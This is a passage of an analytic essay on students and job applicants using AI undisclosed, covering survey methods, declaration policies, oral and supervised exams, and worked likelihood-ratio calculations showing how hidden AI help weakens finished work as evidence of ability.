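A student in the second group who answers "two" may have cheated, or may just like winter and wear glasses. The researcher can't tell which, but because the lists were assigned at random, the harmless statements should be true about equally often in both groups. If the second group's average answer is higher, the difference must come from the added statement.

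Newton surveyed 1,256 students in their second year or above, using six harmless statements. A student for whom all seven statements were true would have revealed the cheating by answering "seven", so Newton offered "0 or 7" as a single answer and counted everyone who chose it as zero. From the list experiment, Newton estimated that 21.9% had cheated with AI in the past year. When asked directly, only 8.9% said they had, and another 9.4% had used AI but didn't know whether it was cheating. Nguyen and Goto (2024), in *Unmasking academic cheating behavior in the artificial intelligence era*, found a similar gap among students in Vietnam, with 23.7% by the indirect method and 9.6% by the direct one.

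Protecting privacy with a list makes the estimate much less precise than asking directly, because the total varies not only with who cheated but also with who wears glasses and who likes winter. The standard error of Newton's indirect estimate is 6.5 percentage points, six times that of the direct one, which gives a 95% confidence interval from about 9% to 35%. Chance could only just explain the gap between Newton's two figures, and the gap is more convincing because the Vietnamese study found one of almost the same size.

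A list experiment also can't correct for confusion about the rules. A student who doesn't think an AI-written plan counts as cheating will leave it out of the total, however anonymous the survey is. And comparing groups of students takes a very large sample, because nobody's answer is identifiable.

### Results by subject

Igor Chirikov, Ivan Smirnov and René Kizilcec surveyed more than 95,000 students at 20 American public research universities for *Generative AI use and misuse call for assessment reform in higher education*, published in *Science* in May 2026. They too used an indirect method to ask about misuse. In an interview with Kapoor for the University of California, Chirikov called the results conservative, partly because students had to recognise that what they did was forbidden. The survey also dates from spring 2024, which he said already felt like "a past life".

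About two-thirds of the students had used generative AI, and Kapoor reports that at least 9% of those users had cheated with it, which would be about 6% of all students. Newton's indirect estimate for AI users was 26%, with a margin of error of about 14 points. The two surveys covered different countries and kinds of university, so they don't necessarily conflict, but neither supports a precise figure for how many students cheat.

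Students who used AI daily were much more likely to have cheated with it (26%) than those who used it monthly (7%). Chirikov pointed out that this doesn't show whether frequent use leads students to cheat or whether students inclined to cheat use AI more often.

AI use and cheating followed different patterns across subjects. Computer science students were among the heaviest users of AI, and arts and humanities students among the lightest. Kapoor reports more cheating outside science and technology subjects than within them. But Reid (2026), in *College student AI (mis)use by major/field*, reads the article's chart as showing roughly similar rates of cheating, with far less AI use in the arts and humanities. Both could be right if Kapoor is describing AI users and Reid is describing all students. For instance, if 80% of computing students use AI and 8% of those users cheat, 6.4% of all computing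 students cheat. If 50% of humanities students use AI and 13% of those users cheat, 6.5% of all humanities students cheat.

Reid, a professor of digital rhetoric, suggests that humanities students may have fewer legitimate uses for AI. A programming student who uses AI for routine code may be doing what the course expects, but a poetry student who has AI write the poem has skipped the exercise. If so, a high share of cheats among a subject's AI users reflects its rules more than its students' honesty. This difference between subjects is also a reason to write separate instructions for each, as Chirikov recommends.

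### The case against compulsory acknowledgement

Chloe Salisbury and Luke Zaphir, who design courses at the University of Queensland, think universities should stop requiring students to acknowledge AI use. In *Four common arguments for acknowledging AI use (and why they are wrong)* (2025), they answer the main reasons universities give for the requirement.

- **It demonstrates integrity.** A student can generate a whole essay and acknowledge it, or write "I did not use AI" whether or not that is true. Both have done what the form required. If teachers then mark declared use more harshly, the university punishes honesty and rewards deception.
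- **It shows responsible use.** A long appendix of prompts reveals little about how well the student judged the answers. Salisbury and Zaphir think a box confirming that the student used AI ethically would work equally badly.
- **It teaches students to use AI.** Students don't learn a skill by listing occasions on which they used it. Somebody has to teach it, set a standard and give feedback.
- **It tells teachers what students are doing.** Salisbury and Zaphir accept that this has some merit, but expect the information to be poor. The best students will write pages that few others would imitate, average students will mention something trivial, and uninterested ones will claim they used nothing.

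The first argument has some support from students. In *Trained to stop learning*, a research project by the British higher education site Wonkhe published in March 2026, Dickinson and Marshall asked students how AI rules worked in practice. They conclude that declarations penalise honest students and catch none of the heavy users. Some students said they had received lower grades because they avoided tools they couldn't confirm were allowed. These are students' own accounts, so they can't establish how often declaring AI use lowers marks. But students decide whether to declare based on what they expect to happen, and 44% of the reluctant students in Adnin and colleagues' survey expected a penalty.

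A university could reduce the harm by showing markers a declaration only after they have marked the work. It could also promise not to use a declaration as the sole evidence against a student. Jeannie Marie Paterson, who directs a centre for AI ethics at the University of Melbourne, told Kohli that penalties shouldn't rest on disclosure alone, since dishonest students who kept quiet would then be better off than honest ones.

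### What a declaration can still do

The Glasgow course is some evidence against Salisbury and Zaphir's pessimism about what teachers can learn from declarations. Maguire and colleagues found from their students' declarations that many teams had used AI to understand the problem and decide how to begin, not only to polish their English. They wouldn't otherwise have known this, and they could use it to check that the assignment tested what they intended. But this was one course, where students could use AI freely. Teachers would probably learn much less where declaring AI use is risky for students.

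Writing a declaration can also be a useful exercise. A student who has to explain why they accepted an AI's summary of a legal problem may notice that they never checked it. Paterson sees declarations as a prompt for reflection that may also discourage some overuse. The Times Higher Education essay *‘Don’t be sorry, just declare it’* reports that 214 students in two successive runs of one course responded well to an approach built on open acknowledgement. A favourable response in the teacher's own course doesn't show that the students learned more. Salisbury and Zaphir are right that the exercise needs feedback, which students don't get if their declaration is an appendix that nobody reads.

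For honest students, the most practical benefit of declaring AI use is protection against false accusations. If a marker suspects that AI wrote an essay because the English is unusually smooth, a student who declared at submission that an AI had corrected the grammar has an explanation that predates the accusation. Gill-Simmen and Shüler tell students that declaring appropriate use protects their integrity and that hiding it puts their record at risk. The protection is limited, since a student who generated the whole essay could make the same declaration. A declaration works best if the student has also kept drafts and the university has clearly said that the declared use is allowed.

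Gonsalves would put more effort into telling students how much AI they may use for each task than into grading different levels of disclosure. This seems the right priority, because clear instructions help every student who wants to comply, including those who would otherwise have thought they had nothing to declare. But even with clear instructions, a declaration isn't good evidence of what a student can do, because the students whose ability is most in doubt have the most reason to make a false one.

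### Supervised and open tasks

Some universities have therefore stopped trying to control AI use in every assignment. They divide assessment into supervised tasks, which certify what students can do without AI, and open tasks, in which students may use it. Salisbury and Zaphir argue that once a university has made this division, acknowledging AI use adds little more than paperwork. *Could ChatGPT get an engineering degree?* made a similar recommendation in 2024, proposing that courses which mainly test factual knowledge should perhaps return to in-person examinations and that teachers should assume AI use in any unsupervised work.

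British universities would have to change a lot of assessment. Students in Newton's survey estimated that, on average, written coursework made up 52% of their assessment over the previous year and unsupervised online examinations another 28%. If the two categories don't overlap, students could have used AI unseen in about four-fifths of their assessment.

The way a university combines the marks matters too. Suppose the open coursework and the supervised examination each count for half of a module, and the pass mark is 40. A student who gets 75 for AI-assisted coursework and 15 in the examination has an average of

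*(75 + 15) / 2 = 45*

This student passes, although the supervised half suggests they learned very little. The examination certifies ability only if students must pass it separately. The university doesn't need such an examination in every module, but it needs enough to cover what the degree is meant to certify.

Supervised exams also have drawbacks for learning. Chirikov told Kapoor that in-class and oral exams cover only a narrow group of skills, because students learn partly by struggling with material over a long period. A three-hour exam can't show whether a student can plan a month's research or build a working app, for example. Chirikov said in Times Higher Education's *Grade inflation much higher in ‘AI-exposed’ degrees* that a general return to traditional exams would narrow "what we are actually measuring" and what universities teach.

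Supervision doesn't keep every student honest either. Imperial classified three of its four AI cases in 2023/24 as examination offences, though its table doesn't show whether the exams took place in a hall or online. Students seem to want some change. Sacerdote and Parris-Bacon (2026) surveyed Dartmouth undergraduates and other American students for *Impacts of AI in Higher Education* and found that graded work outside class had become increasingly unfair because of cheating with AI. Students reported far more misuse by their peers than by themselves. Either they underreport their own misuse or they overestimate other people's, and overestimating it could tempt honest students to cheat because they think everyone else does.

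### Oral examinations

An oral examination can connect the two kinds of task. A student writes a long essay with whatever help the rules allow, then answers questions about it in person. The examiner might ask why the student chose one source over another, or what would change if a key assumption were false. A student who had an AI write the essay and barely read it will struggle with either question. In Dickinson and Marshall's research, 38% of students admitted to submitting work they couldn't fully explain.

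Expecting to be questioned may matter as much to how students use AI as the questioning itself. Students told Dickinson and Marshall that they used AI to test themselves, find counter-arguments and check their reasoning when they expected to have to demonstrate their understanding, and used it without much thought when they didn't. Of the forms of assessment in the study, orals also had the strongest positive correlation with students' confidence about their careers. The first finding relies on self-reports. The second doesn't show that orals build confidence, since courses that have the resources for them may also have smaller classes and better teaching.

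Cost is the obvious obstacle. If the Glasgow course had given each of its 140 students a 20-minute oral with two examiners, it would have taken

*140 × 20 × 2 / 60 ≈ 93 hours*

of staff time, before any preparation or appeals. Examining a random quarter of the class would take about 23 hours. All the students would still have a reason to understand their work, because none of them would know in advance whom the examiners would choose. Questioning only students whom a marker suspects would be cheaper still, but would turn every invitation into an accusation.

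A short oral is also a fairly unreliable way to award a precise mark, because a student may be lucky or unlucky with a few questions. Examiners can estimate the effect with the Spearman-Brown formula, a standard result in the theory of testing. If *r* is the correlation between students' scores on any two comparable questions, the reliability of a total based on *k* questions is

*k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)*

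If *r* is 0.3, a value used only for illustration, three questions give a reliability of 0.56, six give 0.72 and twelve give 0.84. A reliability of 1 would mean that luck with the questions played no part. The formula doesn't cover differences between examiners, which agreed questions and a shared marking scheme can reduce. A university could avoid much of the problem by using the oral only to confirm that students understand their coursework, and basing the mark on the coursework itself. Three questions are usually enough to notice that a student can't explain their own argument, though a poor answer should lead to a longer conversation before any penalty.

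Oral exams may treat some students unfairly. A student who panics or stammers may explain an essay badly despite understanding it, and an examiner may mistake hesitant English for ignorance. The second risk affects many of the students who rely most on AI. In the survey of more than 6,000, about a third of non-native English speakers used it daily and another third weekly. Dickinson and Marshall want universities to run such checks as conversations that help students develop, and to make them accessible to students who find performing live a barrier. Examiners could send the opening questions in advance, allow breaks and notes, or let a student type the answers under supervision. They could still ask follow-up questions that the student hasn't prepared for.

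Written examinations disadvantage different people. Students with dyslexia or ADHD told Dickinson and Marshall that AI was the most effective support they had found, often more useful than their universities' formal adjustments. Students lose that support in a supervised written paper, though an oral might suit a dyslexic student better than writing with or without AI. Universities could let disabled students choose between forms of supervised assessment that test the same knowledge, or allow a specific AI function, such as reading questions aloud, under supervision. The examiner would then know what help the student had without needing a declaration.

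Chirikov suggests that students who use AI ask themselves whether they could explain the work without the tool, and whether they could do a similar task alone tomorrow. An oral exam about the coursework tests only the first. A student can prepare for it by studying an AI's essay carefully, and will learn something by doing so. An examiner can test the second only by setting a new problem and watching the student work on it.

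## How undisclosed help weakens evidence of human ability

An employer with sixty applications, or a department choosing a new lecturer, often has to judge applicants by finished work alone, whereas an examiner can watch a student solve a new problem. Finished work is weaker evidence of each applicant's ability if some of them used AI without disclosing it, and a short calculation gives a rough idea of how much weaker.

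### How much does good work prove?

Good work is evidence of ability only if able people produce it more often than less able people do. Statisticians measure the strength of such evidence with a likelihood ratio:

*likelihood ratio = share of able people who produce good work ÷ share of less able people who produce good work*

Suppose an employer gives applicants a programming task to do at home. Without AI, 80% of able applicants and 20% of less able ones do it well, so good work is 80/20 = 4 times as likely from an able applicant. The employer multiplies the odds that an applicant is able by this ratio. If half of all applicants are able, the odds start at 1 to 1, and good work raises them to 4 to 1, or an 80% chance. A ratio of 1 would leave the odds unchanged.

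Now suppose half of the less able applicants secretly use AI, and 80% of these users do the task well. The other half still succeed 20% of the time, so the less able applicants as a group succeed 50% of the time. The ratio falls to 80/50 = 1.6.

Declarations could repair this damage. If all the AI users declared it, the only less able applicants with good undeclared work would be the 20% who succeeded in the half that worked alone, or 10% of the group. The ratio would be 80/10 = 8, higher than in a world without AI, because half of the less able applicants would have identified themselves. But suppose only 26% of the users declared it, as apparently happened among students at King's Business School. The ratio for good undeclared work would then be

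*80% / (10% + 0.74 × 40%) ≈ 2*

| Who uses AI and who declares it | Able people with good undeclared work | Less able people with good undeclared work | Likelihood ratio | Chance that the applicant is able |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody uses AI | 80% | 20% | 4 | 80% |
| Half of the less able use it, none declare | 80% | 50% | 1.6 | 62% |
| Half of the less able use it, 26% of them declare | 80% | 40% | 2 | 67% |
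| Half of the less able use it, all declare | 80% | 10% | 8 | 89% |

### When able people use AI too

The example assumes that able applicants never use AI, so anyone who declares using it must be less able. Suppose instead that half of each group uses AI, which raises the success rate from 80% to 90% for able users and from 20% to 80% for less able users. If nobody declares it, the ratio of the two groups' success rates is 85/50 = 1.7, hardly better than before.

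If everyone who uses AI help declares it, good undeclared work comes from 40% of able applicants and 10% of less able ones, so the ratio returns to 4. For good work with declared AI help, the ratio is 45/40, or about 1.1. Honest declarations therefore let the employer identify which work is still good evidence, but they don't make the AI-assisted work more informative.

The worst case arises if, among applicants who use AI, only the able ones declare it. Good undeclared work would then come from 40% of able applicants and 50% of less able ones, a ratio of 0.8. An employer who understood this would think an applicant slightly less likely to be able after receiving good work without a declaration. This case is extreme, but it shows that a rule only some people follow can make the evidence worse than having no rule.

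### Job applications before and after ChatGPT

Galdin and Silbert (2025), in *Making Talk Cheap*, tested this reasoning with data from Freelancer.com, a website where employers post short jobs and freelancers apply with a price and a brief written proposal. They analysed 2.7 million applications for about 61,000 coding jobs posted between January 2021 and July 2024. They had an LLM score some 1.6 million of the proposals from 0 to 18, mostly on how closely each responded to the job.

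Before ChatGPT, employers paid close attention to these proposals. Improving a proposal by one standard deviation raised a freelancer's chance of getting the job as much as lowering the price by $25.67. From late March 2024, the same improvement had only the effect of a $14.85 price cut.

Employers had good reason to care less. In the earlier period, a freelancer who scored one point higher on the scale was 1.6 percentage points more likely to finish the job with a five-star rating, after adjusting for price, reputation and country. In the later period the difference was about 0.3 points, which could be due to chance. The later sample was smaller, with 1,659 hires compared with 8,185, but it was large enough to rule out a link as strong as the earlier one. Both figures cover only freelancers who got the job, so they don't show how the rejected ones would have done.

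The time a freelancer spent on a proposal predicted success almost as well after ChatGPT's release as before. Employers can't see that time, so they used to infer it from the text. But among proposals written with the site's own AI tool, those that took longer scored slightly lower.

Galdin and Silbert also simulated a market in which proposals revealed nothing about ability. Employers in the simulation hired the most able fifth of freelancers 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often. These figures are for a complete loss of information, which hadn't happened by 2024, since employers were still willing to pay something for a good proposal. Before ChatGPT, freelancers spent an average of a minute and a half writing a proposal, so the results may not carry over to longer work such as a portfolio or a dissertation.

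Freelancers who wrote their own application letters also lost out. *Signaling in the Age of AI* (Cui, Dias and Ye, 2025) studied 5.8 million applications for programming and marketing jobs on a freelancing site that launched an AI writing tool in April 2023. Only members on certain paid plans could use the tool, and employers couldn't tell who had. After the launch, the correlation between how closely a letter matched the job and whether the employer contacted the applicant fell by 52%. It fell for letters written with and without the tool, although some of those written without it may have come from ChatGPT.

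Cui and colleagues found no change in the overall numbers of interviews, hires or completed jobs, or in wages. This is consistent with the simulation's main result, because employers can hire the same number of people at the same wages and still choose worse ones. But it suggests that the market kept functioning for at least the first five months.

### Telling evaluators about the AI

Telling employers who used AI should help if their problem is not knowing. *Does AI Cheapen Talk?* (Cowgill, Hernández-Lagos and Wright, 2026) reports a 2023 experiment in which evaluators knew which texts had come from ChatGPT users. The researchers recruited 343 people with experience in one of two fields, such as data science or management consulting, to write job applications or business pitches. Each person wrote for both fields, pretending to be an expert in the one they didn't know. They wrote first without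 ChatGPT and could then use it to improve the text. The evaluators, 801 people with relevant experience, estimated the chance that each author was an expert.

On average, the evaluators put the chance that someone was an expert at 45%, close to the true 50%, whether or not the person used ChatGPT. But ChatGPT made it harder for them to tell experts from non-experts, and they offered to pay about 6% to 9% more for further evidence, such as a background check. Cowgill and colleagues put the loss of accuracy at 4% to 9%, but this depends on the measure. The plain average of the squared errors rose only from 0.304 to 0.308, which could be chance.

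A bigger problem is that the texts were poor evidence of expertise to begin with. Over the whole experiment, evaluators gave 36% of experts' texts and 32% of non-experts' texts a better than 60% chance of coming from an expert, a likelihood ratio of about 1.15. Answering "50%" every time would have given an average squared error of 0.25, which is lower than the evaluators' error. AI assistance therefore couldn't remove much information about the writers' expertise. The loss could be larger where unaided work is a better guide to ability, as in the programming task above.

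AI can even strengthen evidence of ability if it helps able people more than less able people. Suppose that, among applicants who write in a second language, 40% of able and 20% of less able people write a good application without AI, a ratio of 2. If AI raises these figures to 80% and 25%, because only the able know what to ask for, the ratio rises to 3.2. In line with this, Cowgill and colleagues found that ChatGPT helped evaluators judge authors from countries where English isn't the main language more accurately, apparently because it helped the experts among those authors express what they knew.

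*Labor market signals* (2026) describes another study of cover letters, in which LLMs improved weaker applicants' letters the most. This didn't win those applicants more interviews, because the improvements were mainly in standard passages that recruiters cared little about. When recruiters learned that applicants were using LLMs, they valued good human-written letters more highly. The calculation predicts this for honest declarations, but the higher value also gives applicants a reason to pass off an LLM's letter as their own.

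### Experience as a substitute

Because the letters were less informative, employers on Freelancer.com relied more on reputation. Cui and colleagues found that the correlation between an applicant's reputation score and being contacted rose by 22%. This favours established freelancers over newcomers, who have no score. *Screening AI-equipped applicants* (2026) cites a mathematical model with a similar result, in which a firm that learns less from application materials gives more weight to experience and may reject inexperienced people who would have done the job well.

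Reputation may also be a poor substitute. Galdin and Silbert estimate that, before ChatGPT, the characteristics employers could see, including reputation, explained only about 3% of the variation in freelancers' ability. Future records will include work done with AI, which weakens them as evidence of unaided ability, just as it weakens bug bounty reputation scores.

### Tests and interviews

Employers who distrust written applications can set a test, but candidates can also use AI on a test taken at home. In *From AI-Free Gates to AI-First Work* (2026), engineering students in India said that students used AI to cheat in the online tests companies use to choose graduates. One thought this was routine. Interviews had become harder in response, and another student described them as "a lot harder than what the actual job might be". The paper points out that a harder test of the same kind makes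 candidates prepare more without measuring the job any better. The reports of cheating are a few students' impressions, so they can't show how common it was.

Reliable figures on cheating in interviews are hard to find. *State of AI Interview Cheating in 2026* (Vijayvergiya, 2026), written for a company that sells interview software, reports that the software flagged 38.5% of candidates in 19,368 interviews, and that 61% of those flagged would have passed. Without the software's false positive rate, we cannot tell how many of them cheated.

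In the survey for *Four Years of GenAI* (2026), only 27% of hiring professionals were very or extremely confident that they could tell AI-assisted work from genuine skill during interviews, while 36% had little or no confidence. Some had moved to live tasks in which candidates explain their work. *Yesterday's Interviews for Today's Engineers* (2026) argues that AI makes it uncertain who did the reasoning behind a correct answer in a remote interview, but that nobody has shown such interviews to be useless. AI has probably lowered the likelihood ratio of these interviews, but no one knows whether it is now, say, 3 or 1.1.

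A test can also stop working when employers allow AI and applicants use it openly. Anthropic gave more than 1,000 applicants a take-home test that involved making code run faster on a simulated chip. It let them use AI, as they would on the job. Hume writes in *Designing AI-resistant technical evaluations* that by May 2025, more than half of the applicants would have done better by handing the whole task to Claude, Anthropic's own model. Hume made the test harder, and it worked for several months, until Claude Opus 4.5 matched the best score any human had achieved in the two hours allowed. If every applicant can get a top score by delegating to AI, a top score has a likelihood ratio of 1, which means it is no evidence of the applicant's own ability.

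Hume replaced the task with unusual puzzles that the model couldn't solve. Early scores correlated well with the quality of applicants' past work, but the puzzles resemble the job much less than the original task did, and a new model might solve them too.

### Publication records

A scientist's career may depend on their early papers, which serve as a work sample. *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Scientific Research* argues that hiring, promotion and grant committees use past output to predict future ability, and that their predictions get worse if they can't separate the author's contribution from the AI's. Recommendation letters lose value in the same way if AI writes them. One manuscript generated entirely by AI received review scores high enough for acceptance at a 2025 machine learning workshop.

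A long list of papers might seem to solve the problem, since one lucky success is more likely than several. Without AI, this is true. If each paper is a separate piece of evidence with a ratio of 4, three good papers out of three have a ratio of 4³ = 64. But someone who secretly uses AI for the first paper will probably use it for the others. If half of the less able researchers use AI for everything and succeed 80% of the time, the ratio for three good papers is

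*0.8³ / (0.5 × 0.8³ + 0.5 × 0.2³) ≈ 1.97*

The ratio never rises above 2, however many good papers the researcher adds. More papers help rule out less able people who work alone, but not those who always use AI. A committee would learn more from discussing one paper with the researcher, or from a talk followed by questions, than from a longer list of papers.

In the model in *The Verification Bottleneck* (2026), researchers know how good they are but journals don't, and weaker researchers can imitate stronger ones more easily when papers take less effort to produce. *Game theory of academic effort and hiring in the age of AI* (2026) models early-career researchers who prepare for whatever recruiters reward, which may be output, understanding or both. If recruiters mainly count papers, it is rational for a young mathematician to produce papers with AI and spend less time learning the mathematics.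 Both papers model incentives, so they can't show how much weaker a publication record has become as evidence of its author's ability.

The closest data come from economics and cover research assistants. Fourie found that between 27% and 32% of institutional working papers credited an assistant in each period from 2022 to 2026, while disclosure of AI use rose from zero to about one paper in six. Papers that disclosed AI use also named more assistants than other papers by the same economist. So junior researchers are still getting credit, but an acknowledgement for "data work" doesn't show whether the assistant wrote the code or asked an LLM for it. A doctoral program therefore can't tell how much programming skill the acknowledgement reflects, just as an employer can't tell how much of a cover letter is the applicant's own work.

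### Answers that have to come from people

Some evidence matters because it comes from a person, regardless of that person's ability. A pollster wants to know what people think, and a company that says its AI outperforms humans needs scores from humans. Researchers often collect this evidence through platforms that pay respondents, such as Prolific, where nobody watches the respondents work.

Cowgill and colleagues recruited their participants there for about $12 an hour. They told participants not to use ChatGPT for the first version of each text, asked them afterwards whether they had, and excluded those who admitted it. Anyone who used it and denied it stayed in the data. Because this would make the two versions more alike, Cowgill and colleagues reason that the true effect of ChatGPT could only be larger than the one they measured.

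Their results also show that the versions online participants wrote with ChatGPT required roughly the reading level of a final-year university student, compared with a final-year school pupil for the others. The ChatGPT versions also had less than half the variance in reading difficulty. A researcher who collected such answers without knowing about the AI would conclude that the respondents were better educated and more alike than they are.

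Opinions are just as easy to distort. Suppose half of the public supports a policy, but 30% of respondents paste in the answer of an LLM that always supports it. The survey would find

*0.7 × 50% + 0.3 × 100% = 65%*

A larger sample wouldn't help, because the error comes from who or what is answering. In an experiment, the AI answers could also hide a real effect. If a message changes the opinions of 10% of human respondents but doesn't affect the LLM's answers, the measured effect would be only 7%.

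AI advice can also make the judgments of an expert panel less independent. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (Yao, 2026) summarises experiments in which AI advice made each person more accurate but made their answers more similar. People lost some of the knowledge that they had and the AI lacked, so groups advised by the AI performed far worse than groups without it. Ten forecasts from experts who use the same model may therefore provide little more information than one, as with peer reviewers who use the same model.

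Asking experts to promise not to use AI isn't enough either, since 22.5% of surveyed ICML reviewers who were banned from using LLMs reported using one. People in ordinary jobs often hide their AI use too. Kim and colleagues cite a study of 48,340 respondents in which roughly half of employees reported using AI in ways that broke their organisation's policy, and more than half reported hiding their use and presenting AI output as their own.

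Hidden AI use also distorts comparisons between AI and people. Suppose people working alone would score 60% on a test and an AI scores 90%. If 30% of the human participants secretly use the AI and match its score, the human average rises to 69%, and the AI's lead shrinks from 30 points to 21. The opposite error can occur when researchers check an AI's ratings against human ones and some of the human raters copied their answers from a similar model. The AI would then seem to agree with people more than it does.

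According to Hume, the person whose score Claude Opus 4.5 matched had relied heavily on Claude 4, an older model. The result therefore compares a new model working alone with a person using an old one. If a report omits that detail, readers might take even an honest comparison as a measure of unaided human skill.

### Is ability with AI the ability that matters?

Many employers will object that they don't need to know what people can do alone. Programmers now work with AI every day, so a test that forbids it may measure a skill nobody uses. Hume refused to ban AI from Anthropic's test partly because people still play a vital role in the work and should be able to distinguish themselves while using AI, as they do on the job. *Yesterday's Interviews for Today's Engineers* suggests letting candidates use AI where that reflects the job, and assessing how they break down a problem, check the output,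 find faults, and explain and change the result.

The objection is right for a lot of work. It is enough to test how well a person works with AI if they will have the same kind of AI on the job, the tasks will be similar, and somebody can check the result. A client who hires a freelancer to build a website, for example, mainly needs a website that works. Tests for such work should allow AI, and applicants who use it well deserve the credit.

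It is less convincing when the job is to supervise the AI. A study that Yao cites found that consultants who used GPT-4 on a task beyond its abilities were 19% less likely to reach a correct solution than those who worked without it. In another, incorrect AI advice led both experienced radiologists and novice doctors to make more wrong diagnoses than no advice did.

An ordinary test of joint performance can miss this weakness. Suppose an AI reads 95% of scans correctly. A doctor who accepts every reading scores 95%, while one who corrects half of the AI's errors and never overrules a correct reading scores 97.5%. On a test of 100 scans, the difference is two or three answers, which could easily be luck. A hospital could instead test both doctors without the AI, or include many scans that the AI gets wrong. If the AI got every scan on the test wrong, the first doctor would score 0% and the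 second 50%.

People may also have to work when the AI is unavailable, and using it can weaken the skills they would then need. Yao reports a study in which doctors found adenomas, growths in the bowel that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of examinations before their clinics introduced AI, but in only 22.4% of the examinations they did without it afterwards. In a school mathematics experiment, access to ChatGPT raised practice grades by 48% but lowered grades in an exam without AI by 17%. A version that gave hints caused no such drop in exam grades. Using AI can also improve people's skills. When an AI assistant broke down at a call centre, workers who had used it still handled chats faster than they had before its introduction.

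How someone used AI during training therefore matters, but it is rarely visible in finished work. Yao tried to trace the difference among 10,419 users of Codeforces, a website where programmers practise and compete unsupervised. Some also took part in two international contests that ban AI and hold supervised finals. Yao couldn't observe AI use, so the study relied on a pattern that AI use might produce: more problems solved at the first attempt, fewer attempts per solved problem and fewer quick corrections.

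Among users who didn't appear in the supervised contests, those whose pattern was one standard deviation stronger saw their ratings rise about 18 points less after ChatGPT's release (6% of the average gain), but there was no clear link among those who did appear. Among recent users who reached the university contest, a larger shift towards the pattern went with higher team scores there, although the evidence was borderline (*p* = 0.055). Yao suggests that some people let AI replace their practice while others use it to practise better, and that a contest without AI separates the two groups. This is plausible, but the evidence is indirect, because solving more problems at the first attempt may also mean that someone has become a better programmer.

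Assessors need to know the test conditions, whether they are measuring ability with or without AI. Scores on a test of unaided ability mean little if some candidates had help. A score with AI depends on which model the candidate used, how long it ran and how much the candidate spent. On Anthropic's original task, where a lower number is better, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 1,790 in a casual session, 1,579 after two hours in a more elaborate set-up and 1,487 after eleven and a half hours. With an improved set-up it eventually reached 1,363. Two equally skilled applicants could get very different results from the same model because one let it run overnight.

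Money can make a similar difference. The students in India found free AI services inadequate for preparing for company tests, and said that few of them could afford better ones. An employer who allows AI without specifying a model may select applicants who can pay for the best one. The fairest way to measure how well people perform with AI is to give everyone the same model, time and budget, and to keep the conversations so that assessors can see what each person contributed.
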